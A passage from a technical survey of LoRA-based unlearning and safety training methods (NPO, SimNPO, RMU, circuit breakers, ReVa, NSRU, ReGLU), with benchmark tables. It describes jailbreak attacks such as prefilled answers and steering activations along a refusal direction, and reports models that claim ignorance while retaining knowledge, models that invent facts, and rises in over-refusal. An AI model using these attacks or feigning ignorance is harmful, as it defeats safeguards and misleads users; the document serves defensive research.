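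They trained rank-5 adapters on OLMo-7B to remove invented stories, invented biographies and some real documents. With γ = δ = 1, a score that combines forgetting and retention reached 0.453 after 20 passes over the data, compared with 0.021 for the competition organisers' NPO baseline. Accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 51.0% to 44.9%. Without L_r it fell to 37.0%, so staying close to the original predictions was a poor substitute for training on the retained answers. K_r mainly slowed training. The best average score was about the same with or without it, but took 20 passes to reach instead of 10. In tests on the 1-billion-weight version, varying the rank from 1 to 100 made no clear difference.

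### SimNPO and bounded losses

SimNPO removes the dependence on answer length. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) describes it as a version of NPO that needs no reference model and divides by the length of the answer. In its simplest form the loss is

L_SimNPO(θ) = (2/β) E_{(x,y)∼D_f}[log(1 + p_θ(y|x)^{β/|y|})]

where |y| is the number of tokens in the answer. It rewards a low average probability per token, whatever the original model's probability was. The damping weight has the same form as before, with q now equal to p_θ(y|x)^{β/|y|}, and the gradient is also divided by |y|. With β = 2, the weight is 0.90 when the tokens have an average probability of 0.9 and 0.02 when the average is 0.1, for short and long answers alike. (The average here is the geometric mean.)

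NPO begins with a weight of 1 on every answer in the forget set, including those the model would hardly ever give. Because SimNPO drops the original model, it begins with a smaller weight on those unlikely answers. The smaller weight could limit the damage Kim and colleagues found when they tried to remove facts a model had never learned, though they tested only gradient ascent. It could also be a disadvantage if the model has learned a behaviour that it does not yet show.

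A developer can also cap the loss directly. If CE is the cross-entropy on the forget set and c is a positive constant, one bounded loss is

L = −c · tanh(CE/c)

Its gradient is the plain-ascent gradient multiplied by 1 − tanh²(CE/c). With c = 5, this factor is 0.96 at CE = 1, 0.42 at CE = 5 and 0.07 at CE = 10, and the total improvement in the loss can never exceed 5. In the earlier example, moving an answer from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻²⁰ would improve the loss by about 0.001 instead of 23, which is far too little to offset serious damage to performance on the retain set. The choice of c matters because an answer that starts with a high cross-entropy gets almost no gradient. JensUn, one of the methods in the Challenger experiment, also uses a bounded loss.

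A bounded loss removes most of the gain from further suppression but doesn't limit how large the adapter's weights can grow. Garg and colleagues' sine adapter limits the weights, though the gain from further suppression remains unlimited. Their paper leaves open whether adding a penalty on large weights to the loss would work as well.

### Suppressing a behaviour

The results so far concern facts and documents, but Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested NPO on behaviours in *Behavioral Couplings*. They first trained Qwen3.5-9B on documents about three invented characters, each with two traits. One character, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages people from keeping human friends. Another is interested in quantum computing because it wants to conquer humanity. After this training, the model showed little or no sign of either trait. They then trained an adapter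 on examples of one trait, such as duck-style explanations, and the other trait appeared as well, in 49% to 93% of answers to questions designed to elicit it, depending on the character.

To prevent this, they added an NPO stage before training the adapter. For each character, they generated 1,000 questions with answers that showed the unwanted trait, and ran 50 updates of 16 examples each with β = 0.1. After they trained the adapter on the harmless trait, that trait appeared in 98% to 100% of answers, and the unwanted trait appeared in none of 100 answers per character.

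NPO suppressed a behaviour that the model was not yet showing, so developers can use an unlearning method before a behaviour appears, provided they know what the behaviour is. Hahm and colleagues knew the unwanted trait when they wrote the forget set, and for that reason they describe the result as a proof of principle. The test was also narrow, with ten questions per trait, each asked ten times, and the questions were of the same kind as those in the forget set. They list no adapter for the NPO stage, so an adapter might do worse.

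### Training on contradictions

LUNE trains only an adapter. Liu and colleagues compared it with gradient ascent and NPO on four factual benchmarks, using Mistral-7B and Llama 2 7B. The table shows the range of results across the four benchmarks.

| Method | Target answer gone | Target answer gone after rewording the question | General performance kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 69–74% | 61–67% | 86–90% |
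| NPO | 82–88% | 75–79% | 90–94% |
| LUNE | 89–92% | 79–84% | 94–96% |

LUNE is ahead in every column, but its loss works differently from the others. Liu and colleagues say that it lowers the probability of undesired answers. The formula is

L(φ) = E[−log P_{θ,φ}(y⁻|x)]

where φ stands for the adapter's weights and y⁻ is a statement that contradicts the fact, such as "The capital of France is not Paris" or "The capital of France is Lyon". Minimising this loss makes y⁻ more likely. LUNE is therefore ordinary training on false statements, and the true answer becomes less likely because the false one displaces it. This avoids the divergence of gradient ascent, since the loss has a minimum at zero.

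Results depend heavily on the choice of false statement. On one benchmark, explicit contradictions removed the target answer 88.5% of the time, hedged statements ("Paris may not always be considered France's capital") 78.0%, and loosely related or irrelevant statements 65.3%. Performance also improved as the adapter's rank increased up to about 16, unlike in Bronec and Helcl's results.

A model that names Lyon as the capital of France counts as a success in these figures. That is a doubtful success for facts, and it is hard to see what the equivalent would be for harmful requests. A false recipe for explosives could hurt the person who follows it and might still contain useful steps.

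### What the model says instead

Gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO train a model to avoid an answer without specifying a replacement. The probability removed from that answer shifts to others, largely according to how likely they already were. One step of gradient ascent on the logits, with learning rate η, lowers the harmful token's logit by η(1 − p), where p is that token's probability. It raises every other token's logit by η times that token's own probability, so the most likely alternative gets the largest increase.

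If a harmful token has a probability of 50% and three harmless alternatives have 30%, 15% and 5%, one gradient ascent step with η = 1 cuts the harmful token to 32% and raises the alternatives to 43%, 19% and 6%. If the harmful token starts at only 1% and the alternatives at 60%, 30% and 9%, the same step lowers the harmful token by less than one percentage point but moves the alternatives to 68%, 25% and 6%. Most of the leading token's gain comes from the other harmless tokens. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect and shows that it gets worse as the suppressed answer becomes less likely. Continued gradient ascent on a rare answer therefore mainly distorts the rest of the model's predictions.

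When training makes a harmful answer less likely, the most likely alternative may be a paraphrase of it. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) tracked probabilities during training and found that gradient ascent first shifted probability to paraphrases of the suppressed text, then made those unlikely too. Under NPO, the probability stayed on the paraphrases, seemingly because the damping that limits damage to the rest of the model also preserves them. If the forget set contains one version of the instructions for making a weapon, NPO could make that wording very unlikely while the model still gives equivalent instructions. Adding paraphrases to the forget set would help only with the ones the developer thought of.

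## Steering objectives, and combining them with suppression

Unlike a suppression loss, a steering objective specifies a change to aim for. In output steering, the developer writes a replacement answer, such as a refusal, and trains the adapter to produce it. In activation steering, the developer trains the adapter to move the model's internal activations toward a chosen vector or away from their original values.

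### Training on a written answer

Output steering uses the ordinary training loss on the forget set, with a new answer y⁺ in place of the harmful one:

L_out(θ) = E_{(x,y⁺)∼D_f}[−log p_θ(y⁺|x)]

If y⁺ is a refusal, this is refusal training. If y⁺ is an invented fact, as in LUNE's training on false statements, researchers call it counterfactual tuning.

Training a model on invented answers keeps it answering in fluent sentences and doesn't teach it to refuse, but it can also reduce accuracy on facts the model should keep. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning*. They made Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct forget real public figures and calculated a *retain cost*, the accuracy lost on the retain set divided by the accuracy lost on the forget set. Plain training on invented passages, for example,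 cut Llama's accuracy by 29.9 percentage points on the forget set and 38.9 on the retain set, for a retain cost of 1.30. They also tested the models on HaluEval, which measures how often a model makes things up. The table shows the retain costs and the change in the share of HaluEval items without a hallucination.

| Method | Retain cost, Llama | Retain cost, Mistral | HaluEval change, Llama | HaluEval change, Mistral |
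|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.28 | 0.45 | −5 points | −5 points |
| NPO | 0.33 | 0.51 | −5 | −2 |
| Refusal training | 0.44 | 0.50 | +14 | −6 |
| Preference training toward refusals | 0.54 | 0.58 | +21 | −10 |
| AltPO (invented answers) | 0.61 | 0.71 | −25 | −25 |
| Preference training toward invented answers | 0.92 | 0.91 | −26 | −48 |
| Plain training on invented passages | 1.30 | 1.60 | −33 | −11 |

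All three methods that use invented answers lose more retain-set performance per point of forget-set accuracy removed than the other four, and all three make the models hallucinate more on unrelated questions. The ratio exaggerates some of the differences. Plain training on invented answers removed only 15 points of Mistral's forget-set accuracy, and dividing by such a small number gives a large result. Llama's improvement on HaluEval after refusal training may only mean that it refused more questions, which raises the score on that test.

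Ye and colleagues trace part of the loss of retained knowledge to contradictions in the training data. Developers often generate each false passage separately, so one passage may give Stephen King's birthplace as Beijing and another as Tokyo. Ye and colleagues used a LoRA adapter to compute a gradient for each passage, then compared the gradients in pairs. Nearly half of the pairs of false passages had conflicting gradients (a negative cosine similarity), compared with fewer than 10% of the pairs of true passages. They then built a consistent set by changing all the facts about a person together and discarding any passage that didn't match. With this set, Llama's accuracy on the forget set fell to 37.6%, rather than 48.8%, while its accuracy on the retain set was almost the same (56.6% and 57.2%).

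Measured against the original model's scores in the main comparison, those figures imply a retain cost of about 0.65 for the consistent set and 0.80 for the contradictory one. The lower figure is still about twice that of gradient ascent or NPO, so contradictions explain only part of the damage. Consistent falsehoods also take more work to prepare, and training on them still teaches the model to say false things.

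Developers who want to remove harmful behaviour can avoid this problem by training on refusals, but this training also affects unrelated answers. The knowledge that the refusal-trained models lost was mostly in question-and-answer form, and Ye and colleagues attribute this loss to over-refusal.

Another weakness is that a model can learn to refuse questions it can still answer. In *Unlearners Can Lie*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) used an adapter to train an 8-billion-weight model to say "I don't know" to questions about dangerous biology. Its refusal rate rose from 5.9% to 15.0%, but its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the same subject stayed at about 71%.

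### Pushing activations toward a random vector

RMU steers activations instead of text. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced it together with the WMDP test. Its loss is

L_RMU(θ) = E_{x∼D_f} ‖h_θ(x) − c·u‖² + α E_{x∼D_r} ‖h_θ(x) − h_0(x)‖²

where h_θ(x) is the activation at a chosen layer, averaged over tokens after squaring the distance for each one, and h_0(x) is the original model's activation. The vector u is random but fixed throughout training, c sets its length and α sets the weight of the retain term. The first term moves the activations for every dangerous text toward the same point. If it succeeds, the later layers receive almost the same input whether the text is about anthrax or smallpox, so they have little to work with. The second term holds the activations for ordinary text where they were.

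Choosing c takes some care because the typical size of activations varies between layers. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes a variant, Adaptive RMU, that replaces c with a multiple of the original activation's length, so the target scales with it. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) replaces the random direction with a vector associated with truthfulness. With this change, Zephyr-7B and Mistral-7B still unlearned, and they also did better on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

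RMU works well on multiple-choice tests. According to the model card *Zephyr RMU*, RMU reduced Zephyr-7B's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2%, where guessing would give 25%. Accuracy on computer security fell from 44.0% to 28.2%. MMLU accuracy fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%, and a score for conversation quality fell from 7.33 to 7.10 out of 10.

A random vector has no particular meaning for the later layers, so the developer still doesn't know what the model will say. When Gu and colleagues asked an RMU-trained Zephyr model about Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of heart risks, it made up a description of the drug. The model refused only 1.4% of about 1,200 questions on dangerous biology, slightly fewer than the original model. Someone looking for dangerous information would get less of it, but an ordinary user could mistake made-up answers for facts.

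### Circuit breakers

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, dropped the fixed target. Their method trains a LoRA adapter until the model's activations on harmful text are at right angles to the original model's activations on the same text. The name compares this to cutting an electrical circuit: once the model starts on a harmful answer, the altered activations should stop it from continuing. The loss on a harmful text x_s and the loss on a retained text x_r are

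L_s = max(0, cos(h_0(x_s), h_θ(x_s)))

L_r = ‖h_0(x_r) − h_θ(x_r)‖

At the start, the adapter has no effect, so the cosine is 1. The loss L_s reaches zero when the cosine does, and the maximum removes any reward for pushing the activations further, toward the opposite of their original direction. Circuit breakers therefore have a natural stopping point, which gradient ascent lacks. At step t of T, the total loss is

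L = α(1 − t/2T) L_s + α(t/2T) L_r

Training therefore starts with only the loss on harmful text and gradually shifts weight to the retention loss. For Llama, α was 10, so the weight on the harmful-text loss fell from 10 to 5 while the weight on the retention loss rose from 0 to 5.

Zou and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct for 150 steps of 16 examples each, which took 20 minutes on one graphics card. They put adapters in every linear layer up to layer 20 and computed the losses at layers 10 and 20. A model without safety training wrote the harmful requests and answers. Llama already refused many such requests, so they removed the requests from some training examples and kept only the harmful answers, so that the activations came from a model partway through a harmful answer rather than one about to refuse. They also added refusals to Llama's retain set to preserve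 its existing refusals.

One advantage of this design over training against particular jailbreaks is that the loss acts on the activations behind a harmful answer, whichever prompt led to it. The table shows harmful compliance rates under some of the attacks, none of which were in the training data.

| Test | Mistral before | Mistral after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 57.8% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
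| Another model keeps rewriting the request | 69.5% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| Optimised string of nonsense added | 88.7% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| Attacker writes the start of the answer | 95.0% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Attacker changes the activations | 73.7% | 6.2% | 91.2% | 8.7% |
| Average of all ten tests | 76.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |

The fourth row is the most informative about refusal training. Llama originally complied with only 12.4% of direct requests, but with 84.9% when an attacker began the answer with a few agreeable words, so its refusals depended heavily on how the answer began. Circuit breakers largely closed this gap, with little loss in performance on standard tests. The average across six benchmarks stayed at 65.4% for Mistral and fell from 68.8% to 68.3% for Llama, although one of the six, a test of common-sense sentence completion, dropped by about two points in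 both models.

A circuit breaker's protection still depended on which harms were in its training data. When Zou and colleagues trained separate models on six categories of harm, each model resisted requests from its own category well, but its resistance to other categories depended on how similar they were to its own. Training on a broad category such as illegal activities carried over better than training on cybercrime alone. The training data therefore needs to cover harms reasonably completely, though it may not need to list jailbreaks. The tests also covered only single requests, not long conversations in which an attacker could approach a harmful answer gradually.

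Circuit breakers raised the refusal rate on 500 harmless English requests from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama. A version of Mistral trained against one particular attack refused 10.6% of them. The count for the circuit-breaker models includes answers with abnormal perplexity as well as those with typical refusal phrases, presumably because some of the "refusals" are gibberish. A user who sets off the breaker by accident may therefore not realise that the model has refused.

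These figures probably understate over-refusal on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Few chatbot conversations involve topics like explosives or fraud, so a general sample contains few such requests. XSTest contains many, but Zou and colleagues included it in the retain set, so it could not serve as an independent test.

They also tried an alternative that needs less computation. It leaves the weights alone and trains a probe to read the activations and stop the model when it detects harm. They set the probe to refuse about as many WildChat requests as the circuit-breaker model did. Over five tests, Mistral's average compliance was 14.3% with the better of two probes and 11.2% with circuit breakers, compared with 80.6% with neither. For Llama, the figures were 6.8%, 3.1% and 32.6%. Monitoring activations throughout the answer therefore seems to provide most of the benefit. However,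 the attackers in these tests didn't try to fool the probe, and anyone who downloads the weights can leave it out, as with a filter.

In another experiment relevant to RMU, they used a single random unit vector as the target in their own set-up, and training failed to converge. A new random vector at each step worked if all its entries were positive, but not if the entries were centred on zero. This is probably because the positive targets all point in roughly the same direction, while the centred targets point in unrelated directions and cancel out over many steps. Two vectors with entries drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 have a cosine similarity of about 0.75 in high dimensions. The failure of the single fixed vector is harder to explain, since RMU itself trains with one, but it may matter that RMU also scales the vector up by the constant c, which needs tuning.

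### Steering toward refusal

Making activations merely different from the originals leaves the output undefined, so Zou and colleagues suggested steering them toward refusal as future work. This requires a *refusal direction*, a direction in the activations along which refusing and complying differ. A common estimate for layer ℓ is

r_ℓ = (mean of h_ℓ over requests the model refuses) − (mean of h_ℓ over requests it answers)

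where h_ℓ is the activation at the last token before the answer begins. Subtracting the means removes what the two groups have in common, such as the format of a chat. Another estimate pairs each harmful request with a harmless one, takes the difference between their activations, and finds the direction along which these differences vary most (their first principal component). Zou and colleagues used the second estimate in the attack in the fifth row of the table, where changing the activations along this direction raised the original Llama's compliance from 12.4% to 91.2%. The direction evidently has a strong influence on refusal, which makes it useful to attackers as well as developers.

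LUNAR (unlearning via neural activation redirection) moves the activations for forget-set questions toward those the model has when it says it can't answer, so the target is a recognisable response. RepBend (representation bending) is closer to circuit breakers. It mainly separates unsafe text from safe text, by pushing the activations for unsafe text away from their original values and keeping those for safe text in place.

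ReVa, the method in *Unlearners Can Lie*, aims at refusal too, but only after RMU has done the unlearning. Gu and colleagues wrote 20 questions that no model could answer, such as how many neurons a particular John Smith from Springfield has in his brain. They gave these to an RMU-trained Zephyr-7B with instructions to admit ignorance and averaged its activations just before each answer. They then trained the model with RMU's loss again, replacing the random vector u with this average r:

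L_ReVa(θ) = E_{x∼D_f} ‖h_θ(x) − c·r‖²

plus a heavily weighted retain term. This average is not a refusal direction in the strict sense, because Gu and colleagues didn't subtract the activations for questions the model answers. It therefore also contains whatever the 20 prompts share, including a long instruction about honesty. It represents not knowing, moreover, and a model that refuses to help with a crime may be in a different state. The second stage trained some of the model's own weights directly for up to 150 steps, without an adapter.

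After both stages, Zephyr refused 60.9% of the questions about dangerous biology, compared with 1.4% after RMU alone. Accuracy on the multiple-choice version was 30.6%, down from 64.7% in the original model, and MMLU was 57.6%, down from 58.5%. Training the RMU model on written "I don't know" answers gave a similar refusal rate of 63.4%. But when asked in a follow-up whether it was really sure it didn't know, that model kept refusing on only 26.2% of the questions, compared with 45.4% with ReVa.

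The follow-up question is a weak test, because a model that tends to answer "yes" passes it. The original Zephyr, which had forgotten nothing, maintained 83% of its few refusals. In a longer test that used rephrased questions, ReVa's refusal rate fell from 64.0% in the first round to 25.5% in the fifth, so repeated rephrasing overcame most of the refusals. The multiple-choice result suggests that the model may have had little knowledge left to reveal by then, but its answers could still have misled the user.

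Gu and colleagues also tried ReVa, the second stage, without RMU. They describe the result as superficial refusal, but the model hardly refused at all. Depending on the layer, it refused between 1.7% and 2.7% of the questions, compared with 1.9% originally, and its accuracy on dangerous biology stayed between 64.4% and 64.7%. Perhaps ReVa works only after RMU has separated the activations for dangerous text from those for ordinary text, so that a small change can move one group without the other. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, and a stronger or longer second stage might have worked alone.

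### Combining the losses

ReVa adds steering after unlearning, but a developer can also train on both objectives at once. *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* (Ju, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called NSRU. Each example in the forget set contains a question x, the old answer y⁻ and a safe answer y⁺. One question from TOFU asks what the father of an invented author does for a living. The old answer is that he is a civil engineer. The safe answer is a short statement that the question asks for personal information about someone's family, followed by a polite refusal and an offer to discuss literature instead. Another language model writes these safe answers before training begins.

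Let ℓ(y|x) be the average cross-entropy per token of an answer y. The loss is

L = E_{D_f}[ℓ(y⁺|x)] − λ_f E_{D_f}[ℓ(y⁻|x)] + λ_r E_{D_r}[ℓ(y|x)]

The three terms make the safe answer more likely, the old answer less likely and the retained answers more likely. Ju and colleagues set λ_f = 1 and λ_r = 0.5 for TOFU, and λ_f = 5 and λ_r = 3 for WMDP. They trained rank-64 adapters in the attention layers of the last 16 blocks for 300 steps. They also used null-space projection, which filters the adapter's input so that the update has almost no effect on activations typical of retained behaviour.

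The suppression term is plain gradient ascent, so it can outweigh the other terms, as it can in gradient difference. If it does, the model may lose the safe answer as well as the answers it was meant to retain.

Ju and colleagues removed the parts one at a time to find out what each contributes, in a test where Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to forget 5% of the TOFU authors. *Extraction strength* measures how much of the end of the old answer the model reproduces word for word when given the question and the beginning of that answer. The next two columns show how much the model's wording overlaps with the safe answers and with the correct answers on the retain set. All scores run from 0 to 1.

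| Version | Extraction strength | Similarity to safe answer | Similarity on retain set | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.96 | 0.07 | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| Full NSRU | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| Without suppression | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| Without the safe-answer loss | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| Without the opening statement in the safe answer | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
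| Without the retain loss | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Without null-space projection | 0.00 | 0.36 | 0.90 | 0.61 |

The version without suppression is the best argument for combining the objectives. It imitates the safe answers so closely that a developer who read only its replies might think it had forgotten the authors. But when given the beginning of an old answer, it still reproduces most of the rest. Training on a safe answer mainly changes how a reply starts. It does little to change what comes after "The father is a civil", because the model never trains on a reply that begins that way. Refusal-trained Llama had the same weakness when attackers wrote the start of its answers.

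Without the safe-answer loss, extraction strength falls to 0, but so does similarity to the safe answer. The original model scored 0.07 on that measure without having seen a safe answer, because fluent English answers share some words. A score of 0 therefore suggests that the output was no longer normal text. Removing only the opening statement has almost the same effect, even though that version still trains on the polite refusal. Ju and colleagues take this as evidence that the opening statement is needed, but suppression may also have outweighed the shorter target.

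Suppression makes even the full method's replies less similar to the safe answer, lowering the similarity score from 0.87 to 0.48. Some of these replies could be good refusals in different words, but the score can't distinguish them from bad ones. The full method also has a forget quality of only about 10⁻⁶, so its responses remain easy to tell from those of a model retrained without the authors. That matters less here, since a retrained model would probably guess at the answers where NSRU is meant to refuse.

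When Ju and colleagues increased the suppression weight λ_f, similarity to the safe answer fell from 0.77 to 0.45, while similarity on the retain set stayed close to 0.96. Extraction strength was 0 at every value they tried. By these measures, the smallest suppression weight was best, and the weight of 1 used in the main results was stronger than necessary. Raising λ_r improved similarity on the retain set from 0.86 to 0.98 but reduced similarity to the safe answer from 0.52 to 0.38. Adapter ranks from 8 to 128 made little difference. A developer who combines these losses should probably start with weak suppression and increase it only if the old answers remain extractable.

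### A doubtful comparison with RMU

Ju and colleagues' MMLU score for RMU, which makes NSRU's advantage over other methods on WMDP look enormous, conflicts with other measurements on the same model. After unlearning dangerous biology, Zephyr-7B scored 56.5% on MMLU with NSRU, whereas they report 23.0% for RMU, which is below the 25% expected from guessing. The model card gives 57.1% for RMU, and Gu and colleagues measured 57.5%.

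A missing retain term could explain the difference. Wizwand's leaderboard of published results, *Knowledge Unlearning on WMDP Bio (test)*, lists RMU both with and without retain data. The table shows its figures alongside the others.

| Result for Zephyr-7B | Dangerous biology | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| NSRU | 27.3% | 56.5% |
| RMU as a baseline for NSRU | 24.7% | 23.0% |
| RMU, model card | 31.2% | 57.1% |
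| RMU with retain data, leaderboard | 31.9% | 57.2% |
| RMU without retain data, leaderboard | 25.8% | 25.5% |

The baseline closely resembles the version without retain data. However, Ju and colleagues say they followed RMU's original protocol, which includes a retain term, so the cause could also be a bad setting or a software error. Their computer security experiment also suggests a complete collapse, because RMU and gradient ascent have identical scores to four decimal places on all three tests. Two very different methods would produce such a match if both models had ended up giving the same letter to every question.

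Most of NSRU's claimed advantage disappears when it is compared with a working version of RMU. On the biology task, NSRU lowers MMLU by 1.2 points, while RMU lowers it by 1.0 according to its model card. NSRU brings accuracy on dangerous biology about four points closer to random guessing than RMU does. On computer security, accuracy is nearly the same, at 27.7% for NSRU and 28.2% for RMU, and NSRU lowers MMLU less, by 0.2 points. But the released RMU model was trained to unlearn both subjects at once, while NSRU's two results have different MMLU scores and so appear to come from separately trained models.

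The faulty baseline doesn't affect the ablation on TOFU, which compares versions of NSRU with one another. NSRU trains on written safe answers, so it might give more useful replies than RMU to dangerous questions, but the WMDP comparison can't show this because it uses only multiple-choice questions.

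## Limiting where the adapter can change the model

A training loss defines what the adapter should achieve, but not which parts of the model the adapter changes. A developer can limit the change by choosing the adapter's rank, which layers receive an adapter, which weight matrices it applies to within those layers, and which directions in activation space it responds to.

### Rank, layers and modules

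Rank is the easiest of the four to adjust and seems to matter least. Bronec and Helcl saw little difference between ranks, as did Ju and colleagues. Xiao, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Representation-Guided Parameter-Efficient LLM Unlearning*, found a modest benefit from higher ranks. Their unlearned model scored 30.5% on WMDP's computer security questions at rank 8, 27.9% at rank 16 and 28.4% at rank 32. Going beyond 16 didn't lower the score further, although forgetting on TOFU kept improving.

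The choice of matrices, or modules, has a clearer effect. Each layer of a language model has an attention block, with query, key, value and output matrices, and a feed-forward block with two or three matrices. In *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs*, Cha, Cho and colleagues (2024) tried to make GPT-Neo-125M forget passages it could recite. Adapters on the query and value matrices, a common choice for ordinary fine-tuning, could not do this within 20 passes over the data. Adapters on the feed-forward matrices succeeded much more often.

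Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, narrowed this down further on three models with 14 million to 1 billion weights. They trained the weights directly, without adapters, and measured how much forgetting survived further training on the forget set. The best target was the feed-forward matrix that controls whether each neuron is active. Training the query, key and final feed-forward matrices damaged general performance too much to be worthwhile. Sondej and colleagues suggest that unlearning lasts longer when it switches a neuron off, because gradient descent can't update the weights of an inactive neuron.

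However, Ju and colleagues put adapters only in attention layers and still brought accuracy on dangerous biology questions close to guessing, so changing attention matrices can be useful for unlearning. There is less evidence about how the depth of the adapted layers matters. Zou and colleagues put their circuit-breaker adapters in roughly the first 20 layers, while Ju and colleagues used the last 16 blocks, but the two methods differ in too many other ways for us to learn much about depth by comparing them.

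### Placing the adapter by importance

Instead of choosing whole matrices, Cha and colleagues tried to start the adapter on the weights that matter most for the forget set. They measure importance with Fisher information, which for a single weight is the average squared gradient of the loss:

F(D) = average over x in D of (∂L(x)/∂w)²

A large value means a small change to the weight w would noticeably change the model's predictions on the dataset D. Since a weight needed for ordinary grammar would score highly on any text, the method divides the value for the forget set by the value for the retain set. A weight with a typical gradient of 0.2 on forget-set text and 0.05 on retain-set text gets a ratio of 0.2²/0.05² = 16. If both gradients are 0.2, the ratio is 1.

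Cha and colleagues next find the low-rank product BA that best approximates W, counting errors on important weights more heavily. They give every weight in a row the same importance, based on the row's total importance, so that they can find BA without a slow search. They then start the adapter at this BA and replace the frozen matrix with W − BA. The sum is still W, so the model initially behaves as before, but the trainable part now contains the components estimated to be most relevant to the forget set. They call this initialisation FILA.

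Their full method, LoKU, combines FILA with a new loss, the inverted hinge loss:

L_IHL = 1 + p(target) − max p(other)

Here p(target) is the probability of the unwanted token, and the last term is the probability of the most likely alternative. The loss lies between 0 and 2, and it moves probability mainly from the unwanted token to that alternative.

The table shows results for GPT-Neo-2.7B with rank-16 adapters after forgetting 32 passages. The dialogue score measures overlap with reference replies, and lower perplexity is better.

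| Method | Weights trained | Passes over the data | Reasoning accuracy | Dialogue | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 52.3% | 11.5 | 10.4 |
| Gradient difference | All | 8.0 | 51.8% | 12.7 | 17.9 |
| Inverted hinge | All | 6.6 | 51.8% | 12.9 | 10.7 |
| Gradient difference | Ordinary adapter | 14.0 | 45.9% | 6.7 | 61.1 |
| Gradient difference | Adapter with FILA | 6.8 | 44.8% | 9.3 | 68.7 |
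| Inverted hinge | Ordinary adapter | 17.8 | 49.6% | 8.5 | 22.2 |
| Inverted hinge (LoKU) | Adapter with FILA | 10.3 | 49.6% | 10.7 | 16.0 |

FILA made training faster under both losses, but under gradient difference it mostly damaged the model sooner. Changing the loss did more for reasoning and perplexity than changing the starting point. Training all the weights with the inverted hinge loss scored better than LoKU on every quality measure in the table, so LoKU narrowed but did not close the gap between adapters and full training. In some TOFU runs, LoKU training continued past its best point, and the model became easier to distinguish from one never trained on the fictional authors.

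### When one weight serves many features

Xiao and colleagues object to scoring individual weights at all. Language models seem to represent more features than they have neurons (superposition), so a single weight can contribute to several unrelated concepts. A weight that matters for explosives may also matter for fertiliser or French grammar, and the retain set may contain no example that reveals the overlap. They expect directions in activation space to separate the two kinds of text better than individual weights do.

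Their method, ReGLU, therefore starts from a layer's outputs, h = W₀x. It collects these for the forget and retain sets, computes the average of hhᵀ for each, and subtracts one from the other:

C = (1 − β)C_forget − βC_retain

The leading eigenvectors of C are directions in which forget-set outputs are large and retain-set outputs are comparatively small. ReGLU puts them in the columns of a matrix Q and starts the adapter at B = Q and A = QᵀW₀. During training, it also adds the penalty ‖BᵀP_B‖² to the loss, where P_B contains the main directions of the retain-set outputs. This discourages the adapter from changing outputs along those directions. A harmless request can still activate the adapter, but the resulting change should be in directions that harmless outputs rarely use.

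The next table shows accuracy on WMDP for Zephyr-7B. VILA refines FILA by correcting its estimates of importance. Xiao and colleagues tuned every method and kept only models with at least 95% of the original MMLU score.

| Starting point | Biology, gradient difference | Security, gradient difference | Biology, inverted hinge | Security, inverted hinge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 64.7% | 44.5% | 64.7% | 44.5% |
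| Ordinary adapter | 58.0% | 37.3% | 54.9% | 39.5% |
| FILA | 59.1% | 41.3% | 60.6% | 37.0% |
| VILA | 49.3% | 26.9% | 63.6% | 38.4% |
| ReGLU | 41.8% | 28.4% | 49.7% | 33.1% |

ReGLU had the lowest average under both losses, and FILA did worse than an ordinary adapter in three of the four columns. These results are weaker evidence against importance scores than they seem, because ReGLU also has the extra penalty. With its starting point alone, ReGLU averaged 39.9% under gradient difference, slightly worse than the 38.1% for VILA, which still scores individual weights. Under the inverted hinge loss, the starting point alone averaged 44.0%, better than VILA's 51.0%. ReGLU also takes less time to set up. For the largest TOFU forget set, FILA needed 23 hours on one graphics card to compute its gradients, while a fast version of ReGLU's initialisation needed about 7 minutes.

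These comparisons leave out methods that don't use adapters, such as RMU. It brought the same model to 31.2% on biology, about ten points lower than ReGLU, and matched ReGLU on security, while MMLU fell by only one point. When removing 10% of TOFU's authors from Phi-1.5, ReGLU's best p-value was about 2 × 10⁻⁸. Garg and colleagues reported 0.786 for an ordinary adapter trained with a loss that pushes predictions toward uniform. The two teams used different settings, but a gap this large suggests that a good loss can matter more than a well-placed adapter.

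### Disruption masking

Another way to protect retained behaviour is to block individual weight changes during training. *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective [Progress Report]*, a post about the MUDMAN project, gives a simple example of why this is needed. Making "Paris" less likely after "The capital of France is" also made "Rome" less likely after "The capital of Italy is", with an effect about 75% as strong. The model seemed to be losing its understanding of the word "capital" as well as the fact about France.

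Most methods let this kind of damage happen and try to repair it with a retain loss. Sondej and colleagues instead compute two gradients for each weight, g_u for the unlearning loss and g_r for the retain loss, and apply the rule

g = g_u if g_u and g_r have the same sign, and g = 0 otherwise.

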